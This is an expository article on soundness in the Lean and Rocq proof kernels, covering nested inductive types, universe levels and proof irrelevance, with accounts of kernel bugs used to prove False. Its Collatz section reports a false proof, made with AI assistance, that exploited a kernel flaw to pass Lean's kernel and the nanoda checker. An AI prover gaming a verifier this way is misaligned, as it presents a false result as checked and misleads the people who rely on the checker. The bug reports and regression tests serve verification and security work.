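To count the nodes of a tree, let both motives be `Nat`. An empty list counts as 0, a nonempty list counts as its head plus its tail, and a node counts as its list plus 1. A root with two leaves has the value (1 + (1 + 0)) + 1, which is 3.

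The second motive comes from the copy. Lean generates a companion recursor, `Tree.rec_1`, which starts from a list of trees, and `Tree.rec` uses it to process the children. Breitner found it odd that Lean used this companion when lists already had a recursor. He defined a version of the companion from `List.rec` and showed that the two always agree, but the proof needed induction, so the equality is only propositional. One consequence is that Lean can't treat a function as directly recursive if it computes a tree's size by running the library's fold function over the list of children.

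With more than one container, the kernel has to put the motives in some order. Lean's `Array` type is a wrapper around a list, so consider a node that holds an array of trees and then an optional tree:

```lean
inductive T where
  | mk : Array T → Option T → T
```

The block needs copies of `Array T` and `Option T`. It also needs a copy of `List T`, which the kernel encounters only when it copies the constructor of `Array`. If the kernel finishes each copy before moving to the next argument, the order is array, list, option. If it puts new copies at the end of a queue, the order is array, option, list. Swapping the two arguments of `mk` changes the order again. The recursors for all these orders prove the same theorems, but a proof term written for one won't type-check against another.

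### Why the written theory fell behind

Lean 3's elaborator replaced nested types with single types much like `Parity`, using a label to tell trees from lists. In the online discussion that Breitner (2024) opened in *kernel extension*, Carneiro called the Lean 3 implementation "both buggy and incomplete". Arthur Adjedj, who has made several experimental changes to Lean's kernel, tried it on a tree type whose constructor took a function from numbers to lists of trees, and Lean 3 appeared to loop forever. Such faults were annoying but safe until Lean 4 moved the translation into the kernel.

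Carneiro told Adjedj (2023), in *more flexible nested inductives*, that he hadn't yet studied Lean 4's rules for these types as carefully as Lean 3's. He thought it possible that nobody had worked out the full scheme for Rocq or Agda, another proof assistant, either. When Adjedj proposed accepting more types, Carneiro wouldn't consider it without a paper proof of soundness, a higher standard than the nested types already in Lean's kernel had been held to.

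In July 2024, Adjedj argued reasonably that extending the translation would add little risk, because the kernel tested positivity and universe sizes on the translated mutual block and so would catch an ill-formed result. Carneiro replied that he wanted a better argument than "it seems like it should work", with a precise description of the semantics and ideally a proof. Adjedj's argument covers only what remains after the translation, and two years later the Collatz proof exploited a term that the translation had dropped before the checks began.

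People who knew the kernel code well expected bugs in this part of it. In October 2024, Breitner wrote that if he had to bet on where someone would find a soundness bug caused by a programming oversight, "the mutual inductive handling would be high on my list." Adjedj agreed, and added that the kernel type-checked inductive types and their constructors but never the recursors it generated. He suggested type-checking the recursors too as a safeguard, and Breitner thought this would add little overhead.

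### What Rocq accepts and Lean rejects

Rocq has no recursor built into its kernel. It has pattern matching and recursive functions instead, with a separate check that recursion terminates, and it builds recursors from these. For a nested type, its kernel substitutes the new type into the container's constructors and tests whether the results are strictly positive. It doesn't type-check the specialised container as a declaration in its own right, and Lamiaux and colleagues show that some odd types get through as a result. One is a version of the natural numbers in which the successor takes two numbers and a proof that they are equal:

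```rocq
Inductive Fnat : Type :=
  | Fnat_zero : Fnat
  | Fnat_succ : forall (n m : Fnat), n = m -> Fnat.
```

Equality is an inductive type, so `Fnat` is nested inside it. A specialised copy of equality would be a relation between elements of `Fnat`, so the copy's type would mention `Fnat` while `Fnat` was still being defined. Type theorists call such a definition inductive-inductive. Rocq doesn't support these definitions in general and rejects this one when users write the mutual version by hand, but it accepts the nested version. Users can do almost nothing with the nested version, because Rocq's termination check rejects the recursor they would expect. Lamiaux and colleagues think that the types accepted through this gap in Rocq's specification are probably harmless, but they have no proof.

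Lean type-checks the copied block, so it rejects `Fnat`. But it also rejects many useful types. Adjedj's example is a type of trees with a bound on their depth:

```lean
inductive Test : Nat → Type where
  | foo : (n : Nat) → List (Test n) → Test (n + 1)
```

The copy would have to stand for `List (Test n)`, but n is an argument of the constructor `foo` and has no meaning outside it. Lean 4.24.0 rejected a similar declaration with the error that the parameters of nested types "cannot contain local variables". This is a serious restriction for people who formalise programming languages. The definition of a typing relation, which specifies the types that programs have, often requires every item in a list to have a particular type, and that type is usually an argument of the constructor.

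Adjedj got around this by giving the copy an index, so that `ListTest n` stands for `List (Test n)`. By October 2024 he had a version of Lean with this change that compiled its whole core library. Breitner was pleased but found the extra complexity "a bit scary".

Neither Lean nor Rocq generates the recursor most users want. Lean's recursor includes a motive for every copy. Rocq's default recursor gives no induction hypothesis for the subtrees inside a list, so users have to write their own. For example, the typing relation in MetaRocq takes about 100 lines, and according to Lamiaux and colleagues, stating its recursor takes another 150 and proving it takes 300.

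### A validity criterion for nested types

Lamiaux and colleagues attribute these problems to an incomplete understanding of nested types and propose a test that checks the container first. They call a container's parameter strictly positive if it stands for a type or a family of types and occurs only in strictly positive positions in the container's constructors. The parameter of `List` meets this definition, but the parameter of `Fn` doesn't because it occurs to the left of an arrow.

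A declaration may pass the new type to a container only through strictly positive parameters, and the new type must occur strictly positively in each argument. Substituting such an argument for the parameter gives a strictly positive result, so a kernel can check positivity without unfolding the container each time. The new type also may not occur in an index, which rules out `Fnat`.

Containers whose parameter changes at each recursive step also fail. Lamiaux and colleagues give the example of a "power list", in which the first element has type A, the second is a pair of As, the third is a pair of pairs, and so on. A tree that held a power list of trees would need one copy of the list type for trees, another for pairs of trees, and so on without end, so no finite mutual block can contain them all.

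To handle types such as `Test`, the translation turns the earlier arguments that the copy needs into indices, much as Adjedj did. It leaves out arguments that involve the new type, because including them would make the block inductive-inductive. The following table compares the results.

| Declaration | Rocq | Lean 4 | New criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree holding a list of trees | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
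| Typing relation whose container uses an earlier argument | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| `Fnat` | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Container that is positive only after computation | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

The container in the last row has a Boolean parameter, and stores an A if the Boolean is true or a function out of A if it is false. Rocq and Lean compute the Boolean's value before testing positivity, so they allow nesting when it is true. The new criterion never computes, so it rejects both cases. Lamiaux and colleagues describe their criterion as a strict generalisation of Lean's, but their own example here is an exception.

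Lamiaux and colleagues also generate more convenient recursors. The one for trees has a single motive P and none for lists, so the order in which the program visited the containers no longer matters. To prove P for a node, the user may assume that P holds for every tree in its list. They built this as a Rocq plugin, which automatically produced the recursor for MetaRocq's typing relation. They suggest that Lean could add such recursors outside the kernel, which would spare users the extra motives without changing the kernel's own recursor.

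They have a machine-checked proof, in MetaRocq, that the translation turns every type that passes the test into a strictly positive mutual block. They defined the new recursors in terms of the old ones only on paper, because no existing framework could handle the typing derivations that a formal proof would need. The recursors' computation rules hold there only as propositional equalities, whereas a kernel applies them as definitional ones. They therefore regard this construction mainly as a sanity check. The work gives Lean and Rocq a written rule that they could adopt, with good evidence that it is safe, but doesn't verify either kernel's code.

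Lamiaux, Forster and colleagues presented the criterion in *Nested Inductive Types for Rocq and Lean* at a Rocq workshop on 17 January 2026. Six months later, Lean's kernel accepted a false proof that relied on a nested type.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. It has been open for nearly a century. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof had no missing steps, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, the main external checker, accepted it.

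Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of `False` and reported it to Lean's developers as issue #14576. The flaw was unrelated to the Collatz conjecture and could have been used to prove any statement.

De Moura writes that Kumar made the proof "with AI assistance", but doesn't name the model or describe its instructions. Kumar may have meant it as a stunt. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* is a post in which two formal-methods practitioners bet on whether a false AI-written proof will survive 48 hours of expert scrutiny. One of them comments that Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" in launching his company, which relies on Candle, a verified proof checker he co-wrote. The same practitioner adds that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Anthropic's model Claude, could tell that it was cheating. If this secondhand account is right,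 a person working with an AI system exploited the kernel on purpose, which is weaker evidence about what AI provers do on their own during training.

**The check missing from Lean.** The bug involved phantom parameters, which are parameters that a type's constructors don't use in their fields. A harmless example is

```lean
inductive Box (α : Type) (b : Nat) where
  | mk : α → Box α b
```

A `Box α b` contains only an α, so b is just a label. Suppose a new type E has a constructor that takes a `Box E 7`. The kernel makes a copy of `Box`, called `BoxE`, whose constructor takes an E. The copy omits the 7. If a metaprogram submitted the same declaration with a non-number in place of the 7, the kernel type-checked only the block containing the copy, where the faulty term no longer occurred. The translation back then restored that term to the finished constructor, so an ill-typed term entered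 the environment unchecked. The exploit derived `False` from there.

Only a metaprogram can do this, because the front end rejects the bad argument in an ordinary `inductive` command. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura called this misguided, since an attacker could also write compiled Lean files directly or alter the program's memory, and a kernel's safety can't depend on an untrusted component to block bad terms. The Lean Language Reference confirms that people could exploit the flaw even when using comparator, the tool for the strict procedure that Lean recommends for suspicious proofs.

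Nanoda type-checked the argument that Lean skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. A projection records the name of a structure and the position of the field to extract, and nanoda didn't verify that the name matched the value. Kumar's proof put a projection with the wrong structure name in the argument that Lean skipped, and nanoda accepted it.

Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report, but Kumar's proof had passed a version from before the fix. According to de Moura, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested, as a common cause, that AI models had recently become good enough to find such bugs. A week earlier, someone using GPT-5.6 Sol had found a different bug in Lean's kernel, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records.

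VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), the bug's entry in the public CVE database of security flaws, states that Lean's own kernel also failed to match the structure name against the value. De Moura attributes that mistake only to nanoda. Lean's developers later made the kernel compare the names when it compares two projections, but the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists this as hardening, not as a soundness fix. VulnCheck and de Moura agree that Lean failed to check the nested argument. VulnCheck rates the flaw's severity at 6.8 out of 10 and warns that building an untrusted project or importing a malicious library is enough to trigger it.

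Lean4Lean had the same flaw because Carneiro had ported this part of it from the official kernel, which lacked the check. In the 2024 discussion with Breitner, he called his code "a carbon copy" and asked the others to tell him about any change to the kernel so that he could keep it that way. An exact copy is useful for proving theorems about the official kernel, but it also reproduces the kernel's mistakes.

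Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that only systems that store proof terms seem to need so much code in the kernel. He adds that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura gave counterexamples from Lean, where an OpenAI system that specialises in cybersecurity had found several more programming mistakes in the kernel. The independent checker nanoda caught all of them.

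Isabelle/HOL, the most widely used version of Isabelle, builds nested data types out of a few primitive ones, so a mistake in the construction can't add a false principle to the logic. Lamiaux and colleagues call its treatment of nested types the most complete of its kind. But that treatment doesn't handle dependent types, so it can't express definitions like the typing relation that Lean and Rocq users need. Under Paulson's alternative, Lean would therefore lose some of the types that make nesting worthwhile, unless someone extended the method to dependent types.

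### The repairs and the question they left open

Lean's developers released the first fix, #14577, in Lean 4.32.2 on the day of Gopinathan's report. It makes the kernel check the skipped arguments. Adjedj's earlier suggestion might also have exposed the bad argument. A recursor mentions the restored constructor, so type-checking the recursor would have checked the argument too.

The exploit is now a regression test in Lean's public collection of checker tests. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* lists results for 19 programs. Fifteen reject the exploit, including current versions of the official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean. The old official version 4.28.0 accepts it.

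Further work uncovered another soundness bug in the same translation. The kernel gives its temporary copies names containing `_nested`, and a user's declaration with such a name could clash with them. According to the Lean Language Reference, the kernel now rejects those names. This bug didn't affect people who used comparator.

The case that Adjedj raised, which led to the second repair, #14582, now also has its own test. Lean's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* describes a type E with a parameter w. One of its constructors contains a nested E with a fixed value in place of w. Nothing is ill typed, so the first fix doesn't catch it. Lean already required the parameter to stay the same when E occurred directly in a constructor, and #14582 extends the requirement to nested occurrences. According to the test's description, a correct checker must enforce this, but the expected result is "either",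 so a checker passes whether it accepts or rejects the declaration.

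## Universe levels

An inductive type can pass the positivity test and still wreck the logic, because it can be too small for what it stores. Take a type of collections, in which `mk X f` stands for the collection whose members are the values f x, for every x in X:

```lean
inductive Coll where
  | mk : (X : Type) → (X → Coll) → Coll
```

`Coll` occurs only where strict positivity allows it. Suppose that `Type` contained every type, including `Coll`. Call a collection regular if it isn't a member of itself, and let R be the collection of all regular collections. To build R, let X be the type of pairs (c, p), where c is a collection and p is a proof that c is regular, and let f map each pair (c, p) to c.

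If R were a member of itself, X would contain a pair (R, p), where p would be a proof that R is not a member of itself. That is a contradiction, so R is regular. But then R and the proof of its regularity form a pair in X, and f maps that pair to R, so R is a member of itself. This is Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. *Stratified Type Theory* (2023) credits this version to Thierry Coquand.

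Lean blocks it by limiting the universe of each constructor argument's type. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, that universe can't be higher than the new type's universe, unless the new type is a proposition. `Type 0` belongs to `Type 1`, so a type that stores an arbitrary X from `Type 0` must itself belong to `Type 1` or higher. The pairs (c, p) contain collections, so their type also belongs to `Type 1`. It therefore can't serve as X, which must belong to `Type 0`, so nobody can build R.

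### Girard's paradox

A type of all types is unsafe even if inductive types are restricted, because Girard's paradox needs only functions. Jean-Yves Girard published the paradox in his 1972 thesis, and Antonius Hurkens found a much shorter version in 1995. *Four Paradoxes and a Proof Assistant* (2026) reports that Hurkens's derivation of `False` takes fewer than thirty lines.

Write `Set X` for the type of predicates on X, which play the part of sets of elements of X. The short version starts from this type:

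```
U  :=  (X : Type) → (Set (Set X) → X) → Set (Set X)
```

An element of U is a function that works for every type X. If `Type` contains every type, it contains U, so X can be U. We can then define one function that packs any set of sets of elements of U into a single element of U, and another that unpacks it. Unpacking returns the original up to a relabelling of the elements. U therefore seems to have a distinct element for every set of its subsets, although Cantor proved that no set has a distinct element for each of its subsets. A few more lines derive a proof of `False` from this conflict.

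With a hierarchy, X ranges only over `Type 0`. U quantifies over all of `Type 0`, which puts U in `Type 1`, so X can't be U and the packing function has no type.

### Lean's grammar of levels

Internally, Lean writes every universe as `Sort` followed by a level. `Sort 0` is `Prop`, `Sort 1` is `Type 0`, and so on. Levels have a small grammar of their own:

```
level ::= 0 | succ level | max level level | imax level level | parameter
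```

A parameter is a variable that stands for any level. Lean's type of lists has one, so a single definition covers lists of numbers and lists of types. Each use of the definition supplies a level for the parameter.

The odd item is `imax`, short for impredicative maximum. It has two rules:

```
imax a 0        =  0
imax a (b + 1)  =  max a (b + 1)
```

In Lean, if `A` is in `Sort a` and `B` is in `Sort b`, then the function type `A → B` is in `Sort (imax a b)`. For ordinary data, `imax a b` is the larger of the two levels.

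The exception for zero keeps universally quantified propositions in `Prop`. For example, the statement that n + 0 = n for every n is a dependent function type from `Nat`, which is in `Sort 1`, to equations, which are in `Sort 0`. An ordinary maximum would put the statement in `Sort 1`, but `imax` puts it in `Sort 0`, which is `Prop`. *Type Checking in Lean 4* gives two examples: a function that takes two elements of `Sort 3` and returns a number has a type in `Sort 4`, but the statement that `True` holds for any two such elements is in `Prop`.

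A universe is impredicative if its types can quantify over all types, including the universe itself. Type theorists allow this sparingly. Rocq once made `Set`, its lowest universe of data, impredicative. According to *critical-bugs.md*, Rocq's public list of critical bugs, this contradicted axioms in the library of real numbers, and the developers made `Set` predicative in 2004. *Four Paradoxes and a Proof Assistant* describes a related contradiction, in which Hurkens's argument yields `False` if an impredicative `Set` also contains, for every statement, a decision about whether it is true. The same classical principle causes no contradiction in `Prop`.

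### When two levels are equal

Two levels are equal if they have the same value for every assignment of natural numbers to their parameters. Blanqui and Vaishnav (2026), in *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti*, and Carneiro both use this definition in their accounts of Lean's theory. It makes `max u v` equal to `max v u`, and `imax 1 u` equal to `u`. But the plausible equation `succ (imax u v) = imax (succ u) (succ v)` fails, as Géran (2023) points out in *Encoding impredicative hierarchy of type universes with variables*. When `u` is 1 and `v` is 0, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2.

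A harder case comes from swapping the arguments of a function. Let A, B and C be types in `Sort u`, `Sort v` and `Sort w`. The types `A → B → C` and `B → A → C` then have these levels:

```
imax u (imax v w)
imax v (imax u w)
```

To show that they are equal, split on w.

- If w is 0, then `imax v w` and `imax u w` are both 0, so each full expression has 0 as its second argument and is 0.
- If w is a successor, then `imax v w` is `max v w`, which is not 0. The first expression is therefore the largest of u, v and w. By the same reasoning, so is the second.

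Géran proves a general equation that gives the same answer without a case split. It rewrites the first expression as `max (imax u w) (imax v w)`, where exchanging `u` and `v` only swaps the arguments of the outer `max`.

An AI experiment showed that Lean's kernel nevertheless rejected an example that depends on this equality. The kernel simplifies the two levels and compares the results, but its simplifications don't cover every case. *Simplification of imax 1 u*, a discussion that Shastri (2022) opened on Lean's public chat, describes a simpler failure. For a type α in `Sort u`, Lean accepted that `True → α` is also in `Sort u`, but rejected the same claim for `Unit → α`, where `Unit` is a data type with one element. The second claim depends on the fact that `imax 1 u` equals `u`.

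The rule has no specification gap here, because it can be stated in one sentence and an algorithm can decide it completely. Gabriel Ebner's Lean 3 checker, trepplein, replaces a parameter first by 0 and then by a successor, and compares the levels in both cases. Géran's method instead writes each level uniquely as a maximum of simple pieces. In the function example, the pieces are w, u and v, with u and v counted only when w isn't 0.

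### Why a missed equality is usually harmless

A missed equality between levels generally makes the kernel incomplete rather than unsound, because it only causes the kernel to reject valid declarations. An AI prover can't use the `imax` example to prove a false theorem, and a user can usually get around the rejection by writing one definition for u = 0 and another for larger u.

But the kernel also has rules that allow an operation only when a type is *not* a proposition, and missing an equality there can make it accept an invalid proof. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-imax-prop"* contains a proof of `False` that works this way. It declares a structure with a Boolean field in `Sort (imax 1 0)`, which is `Prop` because `imax 1 0` is 0. A kernel must not allow that Boolean to be extracted from a proof, since it treats all proofs of a proposition as equal and would then have to treat true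 and false as equal too. Lean's official kernel looked for a literal `Sort 0`, didn't find one, and allowed the extraction. Version 4.28.0 accepts the proof, and current versions reject it.

### Reasons to leave the test incomplete

Carneiro said in the discussion of `imax 1 u` that splitting into cases would be the correct solution but could be slow in some edge cases. Each split doubles the number of comparisons, so splitting on ten parameters could require about a thousand.

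Comparing universe levels already causes performance problems in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. In the discussion *kernel universe normalization issue*, Buzzard (2025) compared two declarations that differed only in the name of a universe parameter. The kernel took about 200 times longer to check one than the other. Lean had ordered the names differently, so some terms contained `max u v` where others had `max v u`. In one direct comparison, making the order consistent made the kernel 700 times faster. Carneiro concluded that Lean should compare the universes before unfolding definitions. Kim Morrison then tested several patches. One made the kernel about 890 times faster on a small artificial example, but none sped up the real Mathlib files by more than about one percent. *Type Checking in Lean 4* says that levels have little effect on performance, which seems too optimistic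 for files like these.

Safety is the stronger reason for caution. In October 2022, a day after proposing the simplification of `imax 1 u`, Shastri reported a mistake in the same part of the kernel. To simplify a level such as `imax u v + 1`, the kernel removed the `+ 1`, simplified the rest, and failed to restore the `+ 1`. Shastri noticed the mistake when Lean rejected a valid example. Eight days later, he found a way to send declarations straight to the kernel, bypassing the elaborator's correct version of the code (Shastri 2022, *Bug in kernel level normalization*).

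Carneiro first replied that nobody should be able to prove `False` that way if Lean was consistent. Thirty-seven minutes later he posted a proof of `False`. It began with this definition, sent directly to the kernel:

```
Univ'.{u} : Sort (imax 1 u + 1)  :=  Sort (imax 1 u + 1)
```

The right-hand side belongs to `Sort (imax 1 u + 2)`, but the kernel dropped the successors, so its check did not detect the difference. Setting u to 0 gave a universe that belonged to itself. Carneiro then applied Girard's paradox, which he already had as a Lean theorem, and Lean reported that the result used no axioms. Lean 3 rejected the corresponding definition.

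External checkers have made similar mistakes. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "level-imax-leq"* records that nanoda once accepted a proof of `False` because it treated `imax u v + 1` as no larger than `imax u v`. Such an error can lead to a contradiction without Girard's paradox. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "level-imax-normalization"* uses one to put the type of Booleans in `Prop`, where true and false become two proofs of the same proposition and are therefore equal. Making Lean's level test more complete would allow a few more definitions, but it requires changing code in which dropping one successor is enough to make every proposition provable.

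### Rocq's constraints

Rocq users usually write `Type` without a level. Rocq invents a name for each universe and collects constraints between the names, such as i < j or i ≤ j. It accepts the definitions as long as some choice of numbers satisfies all the constraints together. Sozeau, in *Polymorphic Universes*, illustrates this with the identity function:

```rocq
Definition identity {A : Type} (a : A) := a.
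```

Rocq assigns A a universe, i. The type of `identity` quantifies over everything in universe i, so it belongs to a higher one. Applying `identity` to itself would require its type to fit into universe i, so i would have to be less than i, and Rocq reports an error. A universe-polymorphic version avoids this because each use gets its own universe. Sozeau warns in the Rocq 9.3 manual that universe polymorphism is still experimental.

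Rocq's hierarchy is also cumulative, meaning that a type in one universe belongs to all the higher ones. In Lean, a type has one universe, and users have to wrap it explicitly to move it to a higher one. Cumulativity is convenient but complicates the theory. Carneiro notes that unique typing, which he conjectures for Lean, can't hold as stated in Rocq, and that theorems about the most specific type of a term replace it. However, Rocq's universe variables never stand for `Prop`, so its levels don't need `imax`.

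Before full polymorphism, Rocq had a more limited form called template polymorphism, which Michelland and Zakowski describe in *Template vs. “full” universe polymorphism*. For an inductive type such as lists, Rocq computes the universe of the list type from the universe of its elements at each use, so a list of small things stays small. This is safe only if the rest of the definition places no further constraints on the parameter's universe. If Rocq misses such a constraint, a type can end up in a low universe while storing things from a high one, as `Coll` would in `Type 0`.

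Rocq forgot some of them for thirteen years. Coq's bug list dates the flaw to the introduction of template polymorphism in May 2006. Developers fixed one case in 2011 and the general problem in August 2019, and three months later they had to fix another variant. The list, in its copy for version 8.20, has seven entries under "Universes", including these:

| Bug | Affected releases | Risk of triggering it by accident | Did the separate checker share it? |
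|---|---|---|---|
| Two template parameters in one universe | 8.1 to 8.3 | Unlikely | Unknown |
| Other lost constraints on a template parameter | At least 8.4 to 8.9 | Moderate | Yes |
| Polymorphic definition captures a global universe | 8.5 to 8.8 | Unlikely, needs a plugin | Yes |
| `Set+2` simplified to `Set+1` | 8.10.0 to 8.10.2 | Unlikely without a plugin | Yes |
| Wrong inference about universes in a section | 8.12 to 8.15 | Possible in complex developments | No |

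The separate checker is coqchk, which rechecks compiled Rocq files. The `Set+2` bug closely resembles the Lean bug that lost a successor. Gaëtan Gilbert, who discovered the `Set+2` bug, also used Hurkens's paradox to exploit it.

Hurkens's paradox was used again in 2026 to prove `False` in Rocq. Rocq lets users switch off universe checking inside a module, and the check should come back on when the module ends. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close* reports that one internal copy of the setting stayed off. Rocq then accepted the proof while reporting that the check was on and that the proof used no axioms. The advisory lists no fix.

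Most of these bugs involve lost information about constraints that Rocq had worked out correctly. Template polymorphism is closer to a specification gap, because Rocq's developers introduced it before they had its full justification. The slides for *Algebraic Universes and Variances for All* (Sozeau and Bezem, 2025) credit that justification to Timany and Sozeau. They showed, for example, that once the equality type is applied to a particular type such as `nat`, its universe no longer matters. Sozeau and Bezem build on this in a new design for Rocq's universe polymorphism, which exists as a branch of Rocq and handles levels built from zero, successor and maximum.

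### The set theory that the hierarchy needs

Carneiro's consistency proof models each universe above `Prop` as a set, which must be closed under everything Lean can build inside that universe, including function types and inductive types. An inaccessible cardinal provides a large enough set. A single proof uses only finitely many universes. In the discussion Rute (2024) opened in *Theory of Lean with n universes*, Carneiro says a proof using n universes also holds in ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals, give or take one.

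Counting universes is difficult. Participants recalled that Mathlib used four or five, and that a program of Carneiro's had once counted five in a statement about the empty set. Carneiro thinks a better counting method would often give zero, but he calls this an open research question. Even one universe lets Lean construct a model of ZFC and so prove that ZFC is consistent.

Covering every Lean proof requires ZFC plus a separate axiom for each n, stating that at least n inaccessible cardinals exist. Bresolin and Mamino's *Reflections on Trusting Lean* describes this theory as ZFC with infinitely many inaccessibles, but its argument uses only finitely many at a time. A single axiom asserting that infinitely many exist would give a stronger theory, because it would prove Lean consistent, which Lean can't do for itself unless it is inconsistent.

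Lean and the theory with one axiom for each n are equiconsistent, meaning that if either is free of contradiction, so is the other. But equiconsistent theories don't necessarily prove the same statements. Bresolin and Mamino give the example of ZFC and ZFC plus the axiom that ZFC is inconsistent. By Gödel's theorem, if ZFC is consistent then it can't prove its own consistency, so adding the opposite claim creates no contradiction, and the two theories are equiconsistent. Yet the second theory proves that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, and no such number exists if ZFC is consistent.

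A mathematician who accepts the inaccessible cardinals, and concludes that Lean is consistent, still needs a reason to believe what Lean proves. Bresolin and Mamino give a reason for second-order arithmetic, which covers statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. They prove that Lean and the set theory have exactly the same theorems in this language, under the usual translation. If someone proved the twin prime conjecture in Lean, it would also be a theorem of the set theory. They have checked in Lean that set-theoretic proofs carry over to Lean, while the other direction relies on Carneiro's model. The result doesn't cover statements about every function from the reals to the reals, because second-order arithmetic can describe particular functions of this kind but can't quantify over all of them.

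## Proofs that count as equal

In Carneiro's set-theoretic model of Lean, all the proofs of a true proposition are the same element. Lean's type theory has a matching rule, definitional proof irrelevance. Carneiro writes it with the conditions above a line and the conclusion below:

```
p : Prop     h : p     h' : p
-----------------------------
           h ≡ h'
```

Once the kernel has checked that h and h' both prove p, it may treat them as equal without comparing them, even if one is a line long and the other is fifty pages.

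This rule causes little trouble on its own, but Lean also lets computation depend on some proofs. Together, these features mean that no algorithm can fully decide definitional equality, the kernel's test covers only part of it, and some computations never end.

### Two copies of the number 3

An element of the following type is a number packed together with a proof that it is below 5:

```lean
structure Below5 where
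  val : Nat
  isLt : val < 5
```

Let h be a proof of 3 < 5 by direct computation, and let h' be a proof of it that combines 3 < 4 with 4 < 5. The pairs `⟨3, h⟩` and `⟨3, h'⟩` are different expressions, but the kernel treats them as equal because their numbers match and their proofs are equal by the rule.

This matters most when other types depend on the pair. Suppose `Row i` is a type for each i in `Below5`. Then `Row ⟨3, h⟩` and `Row ⟨3, h'⟩` are the same type, so an element of one can be used as an element of the other. Without the rule, the user would have to prove that h = h' and convert between the types by hand, as with the lists of length 0 + n and n.

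Rocq's ordinary universe of propositions, also called `Prop`, lacks the rule. Users can add proof irrelevance to it as an axiom, but must then apply the axiom explicitly. Felicissimo, Leray and colleagues (2026) point out in *Definitional Proof Irrelevance Made Accessible* that an axiom also has no computation rule, so a closed expression for a natural number may get stuck on it and never compute to a numeral.

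### When a proof may produce data

If all proofs of a proposition are equal, no function can return different results for different proofs of it. For example, the proposition that some natural number is below 5 can be proved using either 0 or 1 as the example. A function that extracted the example would return 0 for one proof and 1 for the other, so the kernel would have to accept 0 ≡ 1, and `False` would follow.

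Lean therefore restricts the recursor for "there exists". Its motive must be a proposition, so a user can derive further statements from the existence of a number but can't compute the number. Lean's axiom of choice, however, turns a proof that a type has an element into an element of that type. This causes no contradiction because the axiom doesn't have to return the example that the proof used, and it returns equal elements for equal proofs.

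A few inductive propositions escape the restriction through a rule called subsingleton elimination. A subsingleton is a type with at most one element. A proposition qualifies if it has at most one constructor and that constructor stores nothing except proofs and values that the type already fixes. A proof of such a proposition contains no information that a function could leak. Felicissimo and colleagues single out three important cases:

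- `False` has no constructors. Its recursor lets a program discard a branch that can't occur.
- Equality has only `refl`. Its recursor moves data between types that a proof shows to be equal.
- The accessibility predicate, `Acc`, justifies recursive functions that don't simply follow the constructors of a type. An example is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, which calls itself on a remainder.

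For equality, the recursor gives a function called `cast`. It takes a proof that A = B and an element of A, and returns an element of B. If the proof is `refl`, then A and B are the same type and `cast` returns the element unchanged. Any other proof h of A = A is definitionally equal to `refl`, because both prove the same proposition, so `cast h x` is equal to x. The kernel can drop the cast after comparing the two types, without evaluating h.

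Computation on ordinary data is more cautious, as when 0 + n gets stuck on the variable n. A variable that stands for a proof needn't stop a computation in the same way, because proof irrelevance makes it equal to a constructor. This small type shows what can then happen:

```lean
inductive Loop : Prop where
  | mk : Loop → Loop
```

`Loop` has no proofs, because building one requires having one already. A theorem may still take a proof x of `Loop` as a hypothesis. The type qualifies for subsingleton elimination, so for any function f from a type to itself, its recursor defines a function `fix` with the rule

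```
fix (mk x)  ≡  f (fix x)
```

Proof irrelevance makes x and `mk x` equal, so `fix x` equals `f (fix x)`, which equals `f (f (fix x))`, and so on. If f adds 1, `fix x` is a natural number equal to its own successor. This is not a contradiction in Lean, because it depends on a false hypothesis, but it means that a false hypothesis can start a computation with no natural stopping point.

### Why type checking is undecidable

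Carneiro turned this weakness into a proof that no algorithm can decide definitional equality in Lean. His argument uses the accessibility predicate:

```lean
inductive Acc (r : α → α → Prop) : α → Prop where
  | intro : (x : α) → ((y : α) → r y x → Acc r y) → Acc r x
```

Here `r y x` means that y comes before x. An element is accessible if everything that comes before it is accessible. Under the usual order on the natural numbers, nothing comes before 0, so 0 is accessible. Only 0 comes before 1, so 1 is accessible too, and the same reasoning covers every number. A function that calls itself only on earlier elements must therefore stop. The recursor for `Acc` defines such functions and removes one `intro` for each call.

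If h proves that x is accessible, h also yields a proof that each earlier y is accessible. Feeding those proofs back into `intro` gives another proof that x is accessible, and by proof irrelevance it is equal to h. So every proof of accessibility is equal to one that starts with `intro`, and the recursor's computation rule applies to all of them, including variables. The argument then runs as follows:

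1. Choose a computer program M, and let P(n) be the statement that M runs for at least n steps. Anyone can test P(n) for a particular n by running M for n steps. But no algorithm can tell, for every M, whether P(n) holds for all n. This is Turing's halting problem.
2. Assume a proof h₀ that 0 is accessible under the reversed order, in which larger numbers come first. The assumption is false, since 0 would need 1 to be accessible, 1 would need 2, and so on without end. A theorem may have a false hypothesis, however.
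3. Define a function f by recursion on accessibility. Here h⁺ is the proof, obtained from h, that n + 1 is accessible:

```
f n h  ≡  if P(n) then f (n + 1) h⁺ else 0
```

4. Ask whether `f 0 h₀` is definitionally equal to 0. If M stops after 100 steps, f counts up to 101, finds that P(101) is false, and returns 0. If M never stops, f goes on unfolding and never reaches 0.

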